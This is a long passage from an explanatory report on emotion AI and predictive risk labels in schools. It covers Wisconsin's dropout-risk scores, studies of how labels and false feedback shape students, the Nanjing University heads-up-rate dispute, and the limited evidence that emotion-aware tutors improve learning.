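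This rule protects students from random error in the score but not from systematic error. Suppose a student's true chance of graduating is 80%, but something about the student's records lowers the score to 74. With a margin of 6, the range runs from 68 to 80 and the label is "moderate". If better data cut the margin to 3, the range would run from 71 to 77 and the label would become "high risk". The student would be worse off because the margin had shrunk while the score was still 6 points too low.

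The scores sorted students well on the whole. Nearly 97% of "low risk" students graduated on time, compared with 70% of "high risk" students. But a teacher who took "high risk" to mean "will drop out" would have been wrong about most of the students with that label.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect by comparing students just on either side of the cut-offs, who were nearly identical except for their risk category. The "high risk" label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero.

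The study tested whether the system helped, but it also bears on self-fulfilling prophecies. If teachers had given up on students the software labeled "high risk", those students should have graduated less often than similar students just on the other side of the cut-off. The interval makes a drop in graduation of more than about 2% unlikely. This is mildly reassuring about risk labels, at least for students near the cut-off. It doesn't show that expectations had no effect, because extra help could have made up for harm from the label. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), there was no systematic record of what schools did with the scores, so nobody can separate the two effects.

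Many Wisconsin schools may have done little with the dropout risk labels. About two-thirds of the state's districts logged on to the system regularly, and the state recommended starting with the "high risk" students but didn't require it. García Mathewson (*Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, 2023) writes that educators lacked proper training in what the labels meant and how to respond, and that some students found them stigmatising.

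Randomised trials elsewhere also found modest effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial of 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students, in which about half the schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low average grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that the trial also found a reduction in failed courses. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. In these trials, labelling students changed their outcomes only slightly, even though schools adopted the labels to change those outcomes.

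Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) said it was pausing the dropout system and another that predicted college readiness while it looked for tools that better met schools' needs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, published almost two years later, gives the dropout system's dates as 2012 to 2023. Perdomo and colleagues published their study at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness in June 2025.

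Perdomo and colleagues' main recommendation was to stop scoring individual students. Information about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, identified students who needed help about as well as the individual scores did. A tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools. They warn that this result may not hold in places less segregated than Wisconsin, and a school's budget can't show which students are bored. Still, the finding raises the question of whether keeping an emotion profile of each child would lead to better help than knowing that a whole class finds a topic hard.

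### How a profile can seem to confirm itself

Critics of emotion AI sometimes describe a spiral in which a wrong profile makes a student worse, which makes the next profile worse, and so on. A little arithmetic shows when this would happen. Let k be the fraction of the profile's error that turns into a real change in the student before the software draws up the next profile. If the teacher believes each profile completely, the real change settles at

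k × offset / (1 − k)

Leila's offset is 0.10. If k is 0.15, the middle of Jussim's range for ordinary classrooms, the first round makes her 0.015 more confused. The second round brings the total increase to about 0.017, and it never goes above 0.018. Her profile rises from 0.50 to about 0.52 and stays there. If k were 0.5, her actual confusion would eventually increase by 0.10, as much as the original error. If the teacher responded by helping, k would be negative and Leila would become slightly less confused.

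This applies a figure for achievement to confusion, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that expectations would need to have far stronger effects than researchers usually find to cause a runaway spiral. Students who are unusually sensitive to a teacher's opinion, or whose teacher never revises that opinion, would be at greater risk.

A profile can also appear to come true without any change in the student. The offset that made Leila's October profile wrong will still be there in November and December, so the software will show about 0.50 each month even if her teacher never looks at the profile. A teacher who does look may treat the three matching reports as three separate pieces of evidence, although the same error produced them all. In the Pygmalion experiment, the researchers invented the false information and measured the children separately with an IQ test, whereas emotion AI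 software produces both the profile and the later data that seem to support it.

School grades are only a partly independent check on a profile. Jussim reports that teachers' expectations predict school grades more strongly than they predict standardised test scores, most likely because expectations also affect how teachers mark. Bias and self-fulfilling prophecy together often account for about half of the link between early expectations and later grades. Work marked by someone who doesn't know whose it is would be a better check, as would the student's own account of the lesson.

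Researchers could test much of the chain without deceiving anyone by copying the Wisconsin study's method. A dashboard with a cut-off of 0.5 shows "confused" for a student who scores 0.51 and nothing for one who scores 0.49. If teachers treated the two differently, the label would be the likely cause, and later tests could show whether the difference in treatment mattered. The researchers would need the scores that the dashboard hides, a record of what the teachers did and a measure of the students that didn't come from the same camera.

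Jussim advises teachers to hold their expectations flexibly, because "The student's label might be wrong." Leila's teacher may well do this and realise within a fortnight that Leila frowns when she is concentrating. But unless the school deletes the stored profile or lets the teacher correct it, a new teacher who has never met Leila will get the same profile in September.

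## What does being labelled and watched do to students?

Students may see the labels too. Suppose Leila reads in a weekly report that she was "confused" for a third of her algebra lessons. The label could change what she believes about herself. Knowing that a camera is scoring her could also change how she behaves, even if she never sees a label. The evidence on self-belief comes mostly from laboratory studies of adults, and the evidence on behaviour mainly from news reports, although a 1975 experiment tested how a camera affected young children's interest in an activity.

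### A heartbeat that wasn't theirs

In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students ten pictures of semi-nude women and played sounds that he falsely said were their own heartbeats. The sounds changed sharply at five of the pictures and stayed steady at the other five. Other students heard the same sounds but knew they had nothing to do with their hearts.

Students who believed they were hearing their own hearts rated the five pictures as more attractive and tended to choose them when Valins offered some pictures to keep. The students still preferred those five several weeks later.

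Valins thought that a student who heard his heart jump would assume the picture had affected him, look at it again for a reason and find a real feature that he liked. This may be why the preference survived in a later study even after Valins told participants that the heartbeats were fake. Leila might do the same with Tuesday's lesson. If she is labelled confused in the report, she may remember the ten minutes she was stuck and forget the moment she found her mistake. Deleting the label later wouldn't necessarily restore her first memory of the lesson.

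The effect is less dependable for fear. Valins and Ray showed people slides of snakes with a fake heartbeat suggesting that snakes didn't frighten them, and reported that these people then avoided a live snake less. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* describes a partial repeat that added an untreated group and a group whose fake heartbeat suggested that snakes did affect them. The groups showed no significant differences in fear. If false information about a feeling were enough to create it, the last group should have been more afraid than the others.

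It is also unclear whether belief alone produces the effect. *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972) describes three experiments on this question. The first repeated Valins's study while measuring participants' actual physical responses, the second examined the role of attention, and the third used unpleasant stimuli. The physical measurements matter because the sound of a racing heartbeat might make a listener's own heart race. The listener would then be interpreting a real change in the body, which a label on a dashboard might not cause.

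Perhaps a mild preference between pictures is easier to shift than a fear of snakes. If so, a label would influence a student more during the ordinary moments of a lesson, when feelings are mild, than when the student is furious or terrified.

### "Stressed" or "alert and engaged"?

In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) ran a more modern version of the heartbeat experiment, using a sensor that measured how well the skin conducts electricity. Sweat raises conductivity, so the reading reflects arousal but does little to show whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

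This ambiguity let the researchers describe the same type of data in different ways. They compared three versions of the system with 64 participants. One version presented the readings as showing how "alert and engaged" the person was, another presented them as showing how "stressed" they were, and the third gave no interpretation. The wording significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions.

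Participants described how they had tested the system's output, but they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they thought the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such systems to measure their emotions objectively.

Unlike this sensor, a classroom system usually displays a word, such as "confused", and not a reading, so the student has no raw signal to compare the word with. But the student knows that the label came from a camera, and may trust a camera less than a sensor on the skin. An experiment with adult volunteers could test this fairly cheaply.

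False feedback can also make people feel better. Costa and colleagues (2016, cited by Hollis and colleagues) built a wristband called EmotionCheck that vibrated like a slow pulse. In an experiment with 67 people, it kept anxiety lower than in the comparison groups. A school might be tempted to use labels the same way, telling nervous students that they look calm. That could help some of them before a test, but the school would be deceiving them about their own feelings.

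People don't always believe a device's reading of their feelings. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) examined how people react when a smartwatch contradicts them. Users who were certain about their feelings trusted themselves, although a reading worse than they expected sometimes worried them. Some felt better after a more positive reading, but a few felt that it invalidated their negative emotions. An upset student might also feel invalidated by a dashboard that shows "happy". The study was small and its participants weren't schoolchildren.

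Students who are unsure what they feel may therefore be more at risk. Leila knows she found her mistake, so she may dismiss the label, but a classmate who can't tell whether he is bored or lost has less reason to doubt one. Children may be more easily influenced than adults because they have had less practice at naming their feelings, but none of these experiments tested children.

This influence also makes the software's accuracy harder to check. Suppose a system agrees with students' own reports a third of the time. If students see its label before they answer, and adopt it in 30% of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises from 33% to 53% even though the software hasn't improved. A researcher or teacher who wants the student's own account should ask for it before showing the label.

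### From "confused" to "bad at maths"

A label about one lesson does little lasting harm unless the student draws a wider conclusion from it. Labelling theory, which sociologists such as Howard Becker developed to explain deviance, is one account of how this might happen. They argued that a label can push people further into a role because others treat them differently and they come to see themselves as the label describes.

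Stigma is the loss of standing that comes with a discrediting label. In a later version of the theory, Bruce Link and colleagues explained how stigma affects psychiatric patients. People learn the stereotype of a mental patient long before it has anything to do with them. A diagnosis makes the stereotype personal, so they expect rejection and may hide the diagnosis or avoid other people. By avoiding people, they can lose friends and work, which lowers their confidence further.

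A similar sequence could happen in a school. Pupils already know what their classmates think of someone who doesn't try. A girl labelled "disengaged" in her report might expect her teacher to think badly of her, so she might stop asking questions. She would then get less help, do worse and conclude that she isn't suited to the subject. This could happen even if her teacher never read the report, so it is separate from the effect of teachers' expectations.

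But labelling theory grew out of more serious labels, such as a criminal record or a psychiatric diagnosis. A coloured bar that changes every minute probably carries little stigma. A stored profile is closer to a diagnosis, especially if parents and other teachers can read it. Some Wisconsin students found their dropout-risk labels stigmatising. If software misreads disabled students more often, some of them could receive a false label in addition to a disability label that already carries stigma.

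The label "anxious" could lower confidence in a different way. According to the psychologist Albert Bandura, people judge whether they can do something partly from how their bodies feel. A student may interpret a pounding heart before an exam as a sign of being unprepared or of being ready. Seeing "anxious" on a screen supports the first interpretation, and control-value theory would predict more anxiety as a result.

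In a 2010 experiment that Hollis and colleagues also cite, Jamieson and colleagues tested the helpful version of this idea. They told some students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, that feeling worked up could improve their performance. Those students scored higher on the maths section than students who weren't told this. The experiment shows that how students interpret a bodily feeling can affect their academic work. It doesn't show that the word "anxious" would lower a score, because none of the students were given that label.

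*Attribution versus Persuasion as a Means for Modifying Behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975) provides some evidence from ordinary classrooms. Some second-graders repeatedly heard that they were good at arithmetic or worked hard at it, while others heard that they should be good at it or should work harder. Self-esteem and arithmetic scores improved more in the first group. So describing a child in a certain way can change the child, at least when the description is flattering and comes from a teacher. As with the Pygmalion experiment, there is less evidence that unflattering labels have an effect.

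The table sets out how far the evidence reaches at each step.

| Step | Closest evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement changes how someone judges a feeling | Fake heartbeats and skin readings, with mixed results | Adults, mostly in laboratories |
| The person takes the feeling as a sign of how well they will do | The GRE experiment, with a helpful message | University students |
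| A description changes a student's self-esteem and work | The arithmetic experiment, with flattering descriptions | Second-graders in classrooms |
| A false emotion AI label lowers a student's confidence | No direct test found | None |

To test directly whether emotion dashboards harm students' self-confidence, researchers could randomly assign students to see or not see their own dashboard, then measure their confidence several weeks later. Such studies are hard to find, so the harm is still a reasonable prediction and not a measured effect. Its size is unknown, and some students would probably ignore the dashboard.

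### The Nanjing University dispute

In autumn 2026, students at Nanjing University in China received a notice about the "smart classroom" equipment that the university had installed over the summer. According to Wang Xuanhui's (2026) report on the dispute for the news site The Paper, *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议*, the system would record attendance in certain teachers' courses for a week.

Two other messages turned this into a national argument. One was a screenshot of classroom video with figures for attendance, lateness and the heads-up rate underneath. In the other, a teacher told a class chat group that the attendance data would directly affect students' coursework marks and that they could even lose their exam result because of it.

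Journalists then looked up the contract. The winning bid was more than 31.52 million yuan and covered 113 public classrooms on the university's Xianlin campus. The tender's requirements included face detection, face recognition, AI headcounts and AI calculation of the heads-up rate. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) adds that the system could reportedly track whether lecturers were standing, sitting or walking, and flag "sensitive words" in class discussions.

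The screenshot gives some idea of how such a system presents a lecture. It lists 159 expected students, 95 present and 70 late, with an attendance rate of 59.75% and a heads-up rate of 92.63%. The last figure matches 88 raised heads out of 95. One student bending over a notebook would change it by about one percentage point, so the two decimal places are meaningless. The count of late students is also puzzling, because either nearly three-quarters of those present had arrived late or the software had counted some absent students as late.

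Students told reporters that the university hadn't asked for their consent. They worried that the university and the technology company might obtain their facial data. Some said that monitoring the heads-up rate made them uncomfortable even without precise face recognition, so a promise not to identify anyone wouldn't fully address their objection.

Critics also repeated the objection that a student who looks down may be reading, while one who looks up may be daydreaming. The blogger Ye Kefei, translated by China Digital Times, called it "patently absurd" to use the heads-up rate to measure attention. One philosophy teacher told 中国新闻周刊 that the rate in his classes was about 10%, but that he wasn't worried because the most popular teachers when he was a student had got about the same.

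Nanjing University (2026) responded on 4 November with *关于智慧教室系统有关情况的说明*, a statement about the system. The university said it no longer counted the heads-up rate, "considering that ways of learning in class have become more diverse". It planned only to trial attendance counts, to inform teaching reform and course development. It denied that attendance would affect coursework marks. It also said that in teaching the system did not collect biometric data or recognise faces "without authorisation", but didn't specify whose authorisation would be enough.

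The university also explained that the classroom image circulating online was a personal screenshot from online teaching supervision at its Suzhou campus in May, so it is not evidence of what the cameras in the 113 Xianlin rooms were doing in November. But it helps answer a question Wu Shuangjian (2026) raised in *南大启用智慧教室引争议，使用边界到底在哪里*, a commentary for Jimu News, about whether "no longer" meant that the university had been counting raised heads until then. If the screenshot came from the university's own supervision, as the statement indicates, someone there was looking at a heads-up rate in May.

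Not everyone blamed the university. In *高校为什么要考查抬头率？*, the education commentator Chen Zhiwen (2026) recalled seeing a company demonstrate the feature to an approving audience more than ten years earlier. The demand for the heads-up rate comes from a real problem. A lecturer at a provincial university had told Chen that in many classes there, 80% of students were on their phones or doing something else, and that teaching them was like talking to the air. Chen argues that universities now admit many students who lack the habits or desire to study, and that cameras can't solve that.

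### Raising heads for the camera

People can work out what a heads-up rate rewards without knowing how the algorithm works. Ma Xiaolong (2026), in the *Beijing News* commentary *公众为何对“大学抬头率”这么敏感*, cites a 2025 report in the magazine *Southern People Weekly*. The report found universities where someone had reminded students to keep their heads up no matter what, because the cameras were filming. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how common such reminders are, but it describes people performing attention for a camera, which most of the Nanjing commentators only predicted.

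Teachers can have their own reasons to want students to look up. Even without AI, Wuhan University's School of Urban Design gives attendance and the heads-up rate a combined weight of 30% when it assesses classroom teaching, according to 中国新闻周刊. A teacher who ranks in the university's bottom ten twice in a row loses the role of lead lecturer for the next term. At a university in Henan, staff post low rates in a chat group, where colleagues can see them. A teacher under this pressure could raise the rate by lecturing better, but telling students to look up would be quicker.

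The table shows how this affects the measure in an invented class of 100 students. In both halves, 60 students are listening and 40 aren't.

| | Heads up | Heads down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before students know about the rate** | | | |
| Listening | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Not listening | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **After they learn to perform** | | | |
| Listening | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Not listening | 36 | 4 | 40 |

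The heads-up rate climbs from 60% to 93%, close to the figure in the Nanjing screenshot, although no more students are listening than before. Before the change, 48 of the 60 students with raised heads were listening, or 80%. Afterwards, 57 of 93 are, or 61%. Since 60% of the whole class is listening, a raised head is now almost useless as a sign of listening, yet the university would see its highest heads-up rate.

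Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Students who raise their heads are usually listening only while they have nothing to gain by pretending. One psychology teacher complained to 中国新闻周刊 that her students looked up only when she talked about friendship and dating. She could at least tell from this which parts of the lecture interested them and which bored them, which she couldn't have done if they had kept their heads up throughout.

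Performing attention can also get in the way of learning. Nine of the listening students in the table had lowered their heads, perhaps to take notes or work through a problem, and then raised them. Shen Bin (2026) worries in The Paper's commentary *一流学府何必强求抬头率？* that students will pose with their heads up for better marks and that learning will become a performance for the algorithm. Students who are lost have the most to hide, and if they learn to look attentive, the software will overlook the students its supporters want it to find.

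This makes claims of success hard to judge. He Tao (2026), in the Yicai commentary *大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, mentions a university that credited its monitoring system with a 16% rise in attendance and a 14% rise in attention. The attendance figure could well reflect a real change, since students have to be in the room to be counted. If the system judged attention by posture, the attention figure could mean that more students were listening or that more were sitting up straight. A short quiz on the lecture would help to distinguish the two.

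Supporters could fairly reply that pretending to pay attention is sometimes useful, because a student who puts the phone away to look attentive may end up hearing part of the lecture. Teachers already rely on this when they walk around the room, but they can also see what is on a student's desk and ask a question.

Emotion scores encourage students to perform for the software, as posture scores do. The software recognises obvious happiness better than most other states, so a student who wants a good report can smile. Real Life's *Feelings Unremembered*, an essay on emotion detection, predicts a cycle in which people act out caricatures of feelings for the sensors and companies respond with more invasive sensors. It mentions that the emotion AI company Affectiva was experimenting with voice, gait and tiny facial changes. The essay offers an argument rather than data, but the incentive it describes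 is clear. A company selling a measure that people can game will want one that is harder to game, and that usually means recording more.

### What a camera does to interest

Monitoring might also make students care less about the subject. The philosophy teacher who described his 10% heads-up rate to 中国新闻周刊 said psychologists have often found that more external rewards and punishments make it harder for people to internalise a behaviour. He added that too much supervision can lead students to think they needn't study when nobody is watching.

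Lepper and Greene (1975) tested part of this in *Turning Play into Work*. They gave preschool children a new activity and told some of them that a television camera would monitor how they did. Two weeks later, the researchers put the activity in the children's classrooms and discreetly recorded who chose it. Children who had been monitored showed less interest than those who hadn't. Children who had done the activity to earn a reward also showed less interest than those who hadn't expected one.

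The usual explanation is that children infer why they are doing something from the circumstances. A child who does a puzzle unobserved may conclude that it was fun, but if an adult is watching on camera, the child may conclude that the adult wanted it done. Students in Valins's experiment used the same kind of reasoning when they inferred what they liked from how they thought their hearts had reacted.

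The experiment is closer to classroom emotion AI than most, because it used a camera, involved children and measured the result in a classroom. However, the children were very young, the monitoring was brief and the initial activity was designed to be enjoyable. A 19-year-old in a compulsory course may start with little interest, which leaves less for monitoring to reduce. Students may also stop noticing a camera that has been on the wall for three years, which would weaken its effect on their motivation and posture.

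### What students say about it

Students who have spoken to the press mostly dislike being watched. In 2018, when Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School had cameras that scored attentiveness, one student told Chinese media that he used to nap or leaf through other books in lessons he didn't enjoy, but hadn't dared to since the cameras arrived because it felt as if mysterious eyes were always on him. A school could count this change as a success, even though the student described a fear of being seen drifting off rather than more interest in the lessons.

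Eight years later, many students told 中国新闻周刊 that they felt similarly stared at, and that constant monitoring by algorithms had spoiled the relaxed atmosphere of university classes. These comments are good evidence that some students object, but they can't show how many. Reporters look for critics during a dispute, and a student who doesn't mind the cameras has little reason to contact a journalist.

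The 188 people surveyed by Hollis and colleagues showed strong interest in tracking their own stress and emotions automatically, but they were thinking of tools that would report to them. A classroom system reports to someone with power over the student's marks, so interest in self-tracking doesn't imply consent to it.

Some students would probably welcome a teacher who noticed that they were struggling, particularly if they were too shy to raise a hand. Surveys of students whose own lessons include emotion AI are scarce, so nobody can say how many students feel this way or whether they would accept a camera in exchange for being noticed. A useful survey would ask about being noticed and being filmed separately, because a student may want his maths teacher to know that he is lost today but not want the school to have a record of it next year.

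## Does acting on detected emotions help students learn?

A system that makes mistakes could still help students if its responses did more good than harm. The best evidence for this comes from AutoTutor, a conversational tutoring program. A version that responded to emotions helped beginners learn more in their second half-hour, but more knowledgeable students learned less with it in their first half-hour. The beginners' gain could also have come from extra encouragement rather than from detecting emotions. Two experiments that tried to separate these explanations found no significant benefit from detection, though both were small.

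Newer studies also report gains. In *MathBuddy*, Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025) tested a maths tutor that combines a language model with emotion detection. Luján-Mora and colleagues added an emotion detector to Moodle. The table compares both with AutoTutor.

| System | Participants | Comparison | Length | Result | Does it show that detection helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective AutoTutor | 84 learners | Regular AutoTutor | Two 30-minute sessions | Beginners learned more in the second session | No, because they also got more encouragement |
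| MathBuddy | 30 people aged 15 to 55 | The same people with emotion responses switched off | Two sessions of up to 10 minutes | Higher satisfaction, but no published test scores | No |
| Moodle detector | 150 students, 58 of them in the field test | Results from before the system | One semester before and one after | Average performance rose from 71.2% to 79.7% | No, because there was no control group |

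### Which students AutoTutor helped

D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser describe the emotion-responsive version of AutoTutor in *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (2011). The system used the conversation and the student's face and body movements to judge whether the student was bored, confused, frustrated or neutral. It was right about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

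When the software detected one of the three unpleasant states, an animated tutor made a supportive remark with a matching expression and tone of voice. The tutor blamed the material or itself, never the student. In one reply to confusion, it said that the material could be confusing and ended, "Just keep going and I am sure you will get it." The detected emotion affected only this encouragement, not which hint or question came next.

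The researchers randomly assigned 84 students to the affective or the regular tutor for two sessions on different computing topics. They measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved. A student who went from 40% to 70% on the test, for example, gained 30 of a possible 60 points, or 50%.

In the second session, students who had started in the lower half of the class learned more with the affective tutor, by 0.71 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in this group would have outscored about 76% of similar students who used the regular tutor. They also did better on related topics that the tutor hadn't covered. They had no such advantage in the first session. Students who started in the upper half didn't benefit in either session, and in the first they learned less with the affective tutor.

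Each of these comparisons has only about 21 students per group. A rough 95% range for the beginners' gain is 0.1 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the real benefit could be very small or very large.

D'Mello and colleagues concluded that a tutor shouldn't offer support until students need it. This is sensible advice, but a tutor could follow it without detecting emotions, for example by encouraging students who did badly on the first test and had already worked for half an hour.

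The tutor's manner might also explain the gain. In *Tough Love*, students read about computers while an animated agent responded with either positive or negative emotion. The displayed emotion affected only students with little prior knowledge, the same group that benefited from the affective AutoTutor.

### Testing whether detection matters

To test whether detecting emotions helps students learn, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same help at times unrelated to what the students feel. If that group learns just as much, schools can provide the help without the detector.

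*I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutoring systems that respond to emotions, describes an experiment by Forbes-Riley and Litman. They tested a physics tutor that used students' voices, words and dialogue to detect uncertainty. When a student gave a correct answer but seemed unsure, the tutor added an explanation or more questions. The researchers randomly assigned 72 students to get this extra teaching when they seemed uncertain, to get it at random points, or not to get it.

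Students who got the extra teaching when they seemed uncertain learned slightly more than the other groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With about 24 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of around 0.8 standard deviations. Detection errors also meant that the tutor responded to real uncertainty less often. The experiment would be worth repeating with a better detector, which might produce a clearer benefit.

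Burleson and Picard used a similar control with 61 children aged 11 to 13 who were solving a puzzle. For some children, an animated companion copied their expressions and posture after a four-second delay. For others, its movements came from recordings based on average participants. They found no significant differences in outcomes such as perseverance and frustration. Girls who got both the copying and encouraging messages reported less frustration than girls who got only one, but each group had only seven or eight children, so the difference could easily be chance.

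GazeTutor, which detected wandering attention rather than emotion, had a more encouraging result. When its eye tracker suggested that a learner's attention had drifted, it told them to look back at the screen and repeated what they had missed. In one study, 48 learners used it with and without these responses, and they scored higher on questions requiring deep reasoning when the responses were on. But the repetition also gave them more teaching, which may explain some of the gain. Students with high academic aptitude gained much more than average, while those with low aptitude did somewhat worse. AutoTutor's encouragement had helped beginners, but GazeTutor's results show that a school can't assume responsive tutoring will help the weakest students.

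### MathBuddy's happier users

MathBuddy combines emotions detected from a webcam and from the student's typed messages into a single positive, neutral or negative label. It then prompts the language model to challenge a student who seems positive and motivate one who seems negative.

Each of the 30 participants solved one geometry problem and one probability problem, in random order, and the tutor responded to their emotions during only one of the two. Most were from the researchers' own university. Participants generally rated the tutor more highly when it responded to their emotions. They also took short knowledge tests before and after the sessions, but Kar and colleagues don't report the scores, so the study doesn't show whether anyone learned more.

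Participants' positive expressions lasted 1.14 seconds on average with the responses on and 0.93 seconds with them off. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but it was one of three such comparisons, and positive expressions that last about 0.2 seconds longer are weak evidence of better learning.

The participants then reviewed the system's emotion labels and corrected any they thought were wrong. By this standard, MathBuddy was right 60% of the time. It detected 98% of negative states, but only 57% of its negative labels were correct. It recognised only 15% of neutral states, because its rules assigned a positive or negative label whenever either the face or the text suggested one.

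These figures imply that MathBuddy labelled more than three-quarters of the messages negative. A program that labelled every message negative would have been right about half the time. So when the emotion responses were on, the tutor mostly received instructions to motivate people. Participants may have given higher ratings because they liked encouragement, whether or not it matched their feelings.

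The paper's headline result, a "23 point performance gain", is the increase in how often a scoring model rated the tutor's replies above reference replies in a set of recorded conversations, from 59% to 82%. It does not measure whether students got better at maths. That test used emotions detected from text alone. When the researchers gave the tutor more detailed teaching instructions, the figure was 46% both with and without emotion detection.

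Kar and colleagues also tested a smaller model. Giving it only the emotion label made its replies worse, and the replies improved only when the researchers added advice on how to respond. They didn't test the advice alone, so it might account for the whole improvement.

### The 12% gain in Moodle

Luján-Mora and colleagues report that students' average performance rose by 12% in relative terms after the Moodle system was introduced, from 71.2% to 79.7%. That increase of 8.5 percentage points would be a large improvement for a whole class.

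But the study compared one semester with another, without a control group taking the same courses without the system. The courses may have become easier, or the students more used to university. The researchers ran no significance tests and acknowledge that the results don't show that the system caused the improvement. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the grades come from all 150 participants or only the 58 who tried the system in the field.

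The system also changed several things at once. Students received encouraging messages and advice on concentration, while teachers saw reports on the class's emotions. Teachers said the stress reports helped them adjust workloads during midterms. If they set less work, grades could have risen because the courses were easier. A lighter workload might have been good for stressed students, but the higher grades wouldn't show that they had learned more.

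*An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback* (2026) has a similar problem. Adults practised giving presentations for 30 days with feedback on their emotional expression, and software scored their videos before and after. A month of practice may well improve people's presentations even without such feedback.

Feedback alone can help students a great deal. The meta-analysis *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students’ Learning?* combined 37 studies of AI teaching agents and found an average benefit of about 0.26 standard deviations, and 0.66 for agents based on feedback. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, found that students tutored by LearnLM under human supervision did better on a new kind of problem. LearnLM is also the model family behind the best version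 of MathBuddy. Researchers who add a good AI tutor and an emotion detector at the same time could therefore mistake the tutor's benefits for the detector's.

Studies that look at the emotional part more directly have found less benefit. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), human judges compared AI tutors that used students' facial expressions with tutors that didn't. They generally rated the two about equally good at teaching, though they sometimes preferred the expression-aware version. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how confused students responded to an AI tutor's reply. Encouraging or sympathetic language had no detectable link with whether the student understood more, or was confused again, in the next message. It could still have helped students persist for longer,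 which the study didn't measure.

### When a correct label leads to the wrong response

Even if software detected emotions perfectly, teachers would still have to decide how to respond. Suppose Leila is confused because two steps in her algebra seem to contradict each other. If the software immediately explains why they don't, she may feel better but lose the chance to work it out herself.

D'Mello and colleagues deliberately confused learners in two experiments. The learners, 63 in the first experiment and 76 in the second, discussed flawed scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some conversations, the characters contradicted each other or gave false information, and the learner had to decide who was right. Some learners later got a short text that could help them resolve their confusion.

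When the contradictions confused learners, they did substantially better on later tests, including ones that asked them to apply the ideas to new cases. The contradictions made no difference when learners weren't confused. This doesn't prove that confusion caused the improvement, because learners who noticed a contradiction may also have been paying closer attention. D'Mello and colleagues think the benefit comes from the effort of resolving confusion.

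"Productive confusion" is confusion about the material that a student works on and can resolve, with help available if needed. A student who can't understand a question because the worksheet is missing a page isn't productively confused. A camera may record the same frown in both cases, but only the student with the missing page needs help straight away.

Frustration also has different causes. Tokhtarov, Toxanbayeva and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Analysis of Student Frustration*, used technical faults, hard problems and delayed feedback to frustrate 160 university students in Kazakhstan. Their software was 84% accurate, measured against instructors' judgements. But the label "frustrated" doesn't show whether a student needs a technical fault fixed, needs feedback, or is stuck on a hard problem and may need a hint or more time. The researchers leave the long-term effects on learning to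 future work.

Boredom is just as ambiguous. *Towards an Understanding of Affect* found that boredom was more common when students knew the material poorly, though teachers might assume that bored students need harder work. A system that gave every bored student a harder problem would often make things worse. The paper also found that frustration was common on both very difficult and very easy material.

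Encouragement can also backfire. In research cited by D'Mello and colleagues, telling students who were weak at maths how relevant it was to their lives made them value it less, apparently because they found the message threatening. The same message might suit a capable student who can't see the point of the lesson.

### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. An unnecessary hint may waste a few seconds, while an entry in a student's permanent record can mislead a teacher years later.

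In the 40-minute lesson described earlier, the system raised 125 frustration alarms for 25 students, and 95 were false. If each alarm offered a hint on the student's own screen, the average student would get about four unnecessary offers and, at ten seconds per offer, lose about 40 seconds. That would be annoying but tolerable, particularly if students could decline the hint or switch the offers off.

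If each alarm went to the teacher instead, and the teacher spent 20 seconds checking on the student, the checks would take about 42 minutes and leave no time to teach. False alarms would also draw attention away from students who needed help, and a student might be embarrassed when the teacher came over. The teacher could, however, look at the student's work or ask a question before acting on the alarm.

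If the school stored each alarm under the student's name, 100 such lessons would add 9,500 false entries, or 380 per student. *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* argues that keeping emotion detection separate from attendance and session records limits its adoption. Linking them would save teachers some work but also attach each mistake to a named student and a date. The student might not remember the lesson by the time anyone questioned the entry.

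A school can estimate how accurate the alarms need to be by comparing the benefit of a correct response with the harm of a wrong one. Responding is worthwhile on average when

precision > harm / (benefit + harm)

The values in this table are invented, but they show how the requirement changes.

| Response | Benefit if correct | Harm if wrong | Minimum precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional hint that only the student sees | 5 | 1 | 17% |
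| Alert to the teacher | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Entry in a permanent record | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The detector in the example has a precision of 24%. With these values, that is high enough for offering a hint, but too low for alerting the teacher and far too low for making a permanent record. The benefit of a record is set low here because the entry comes too late to help with the lesson. A counsellor who found old records useful might set it higher, but a false entry would still do harm.

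A private hint can do more harm than the table indicates if it interrupts productive confusion. To reduce this risk, the software could wait a few minutes, ask whether the student wants help and give a small clue before a full explanation. It could also delete the emotion label as soon as it offers help.

### Finding students who need help without a camera

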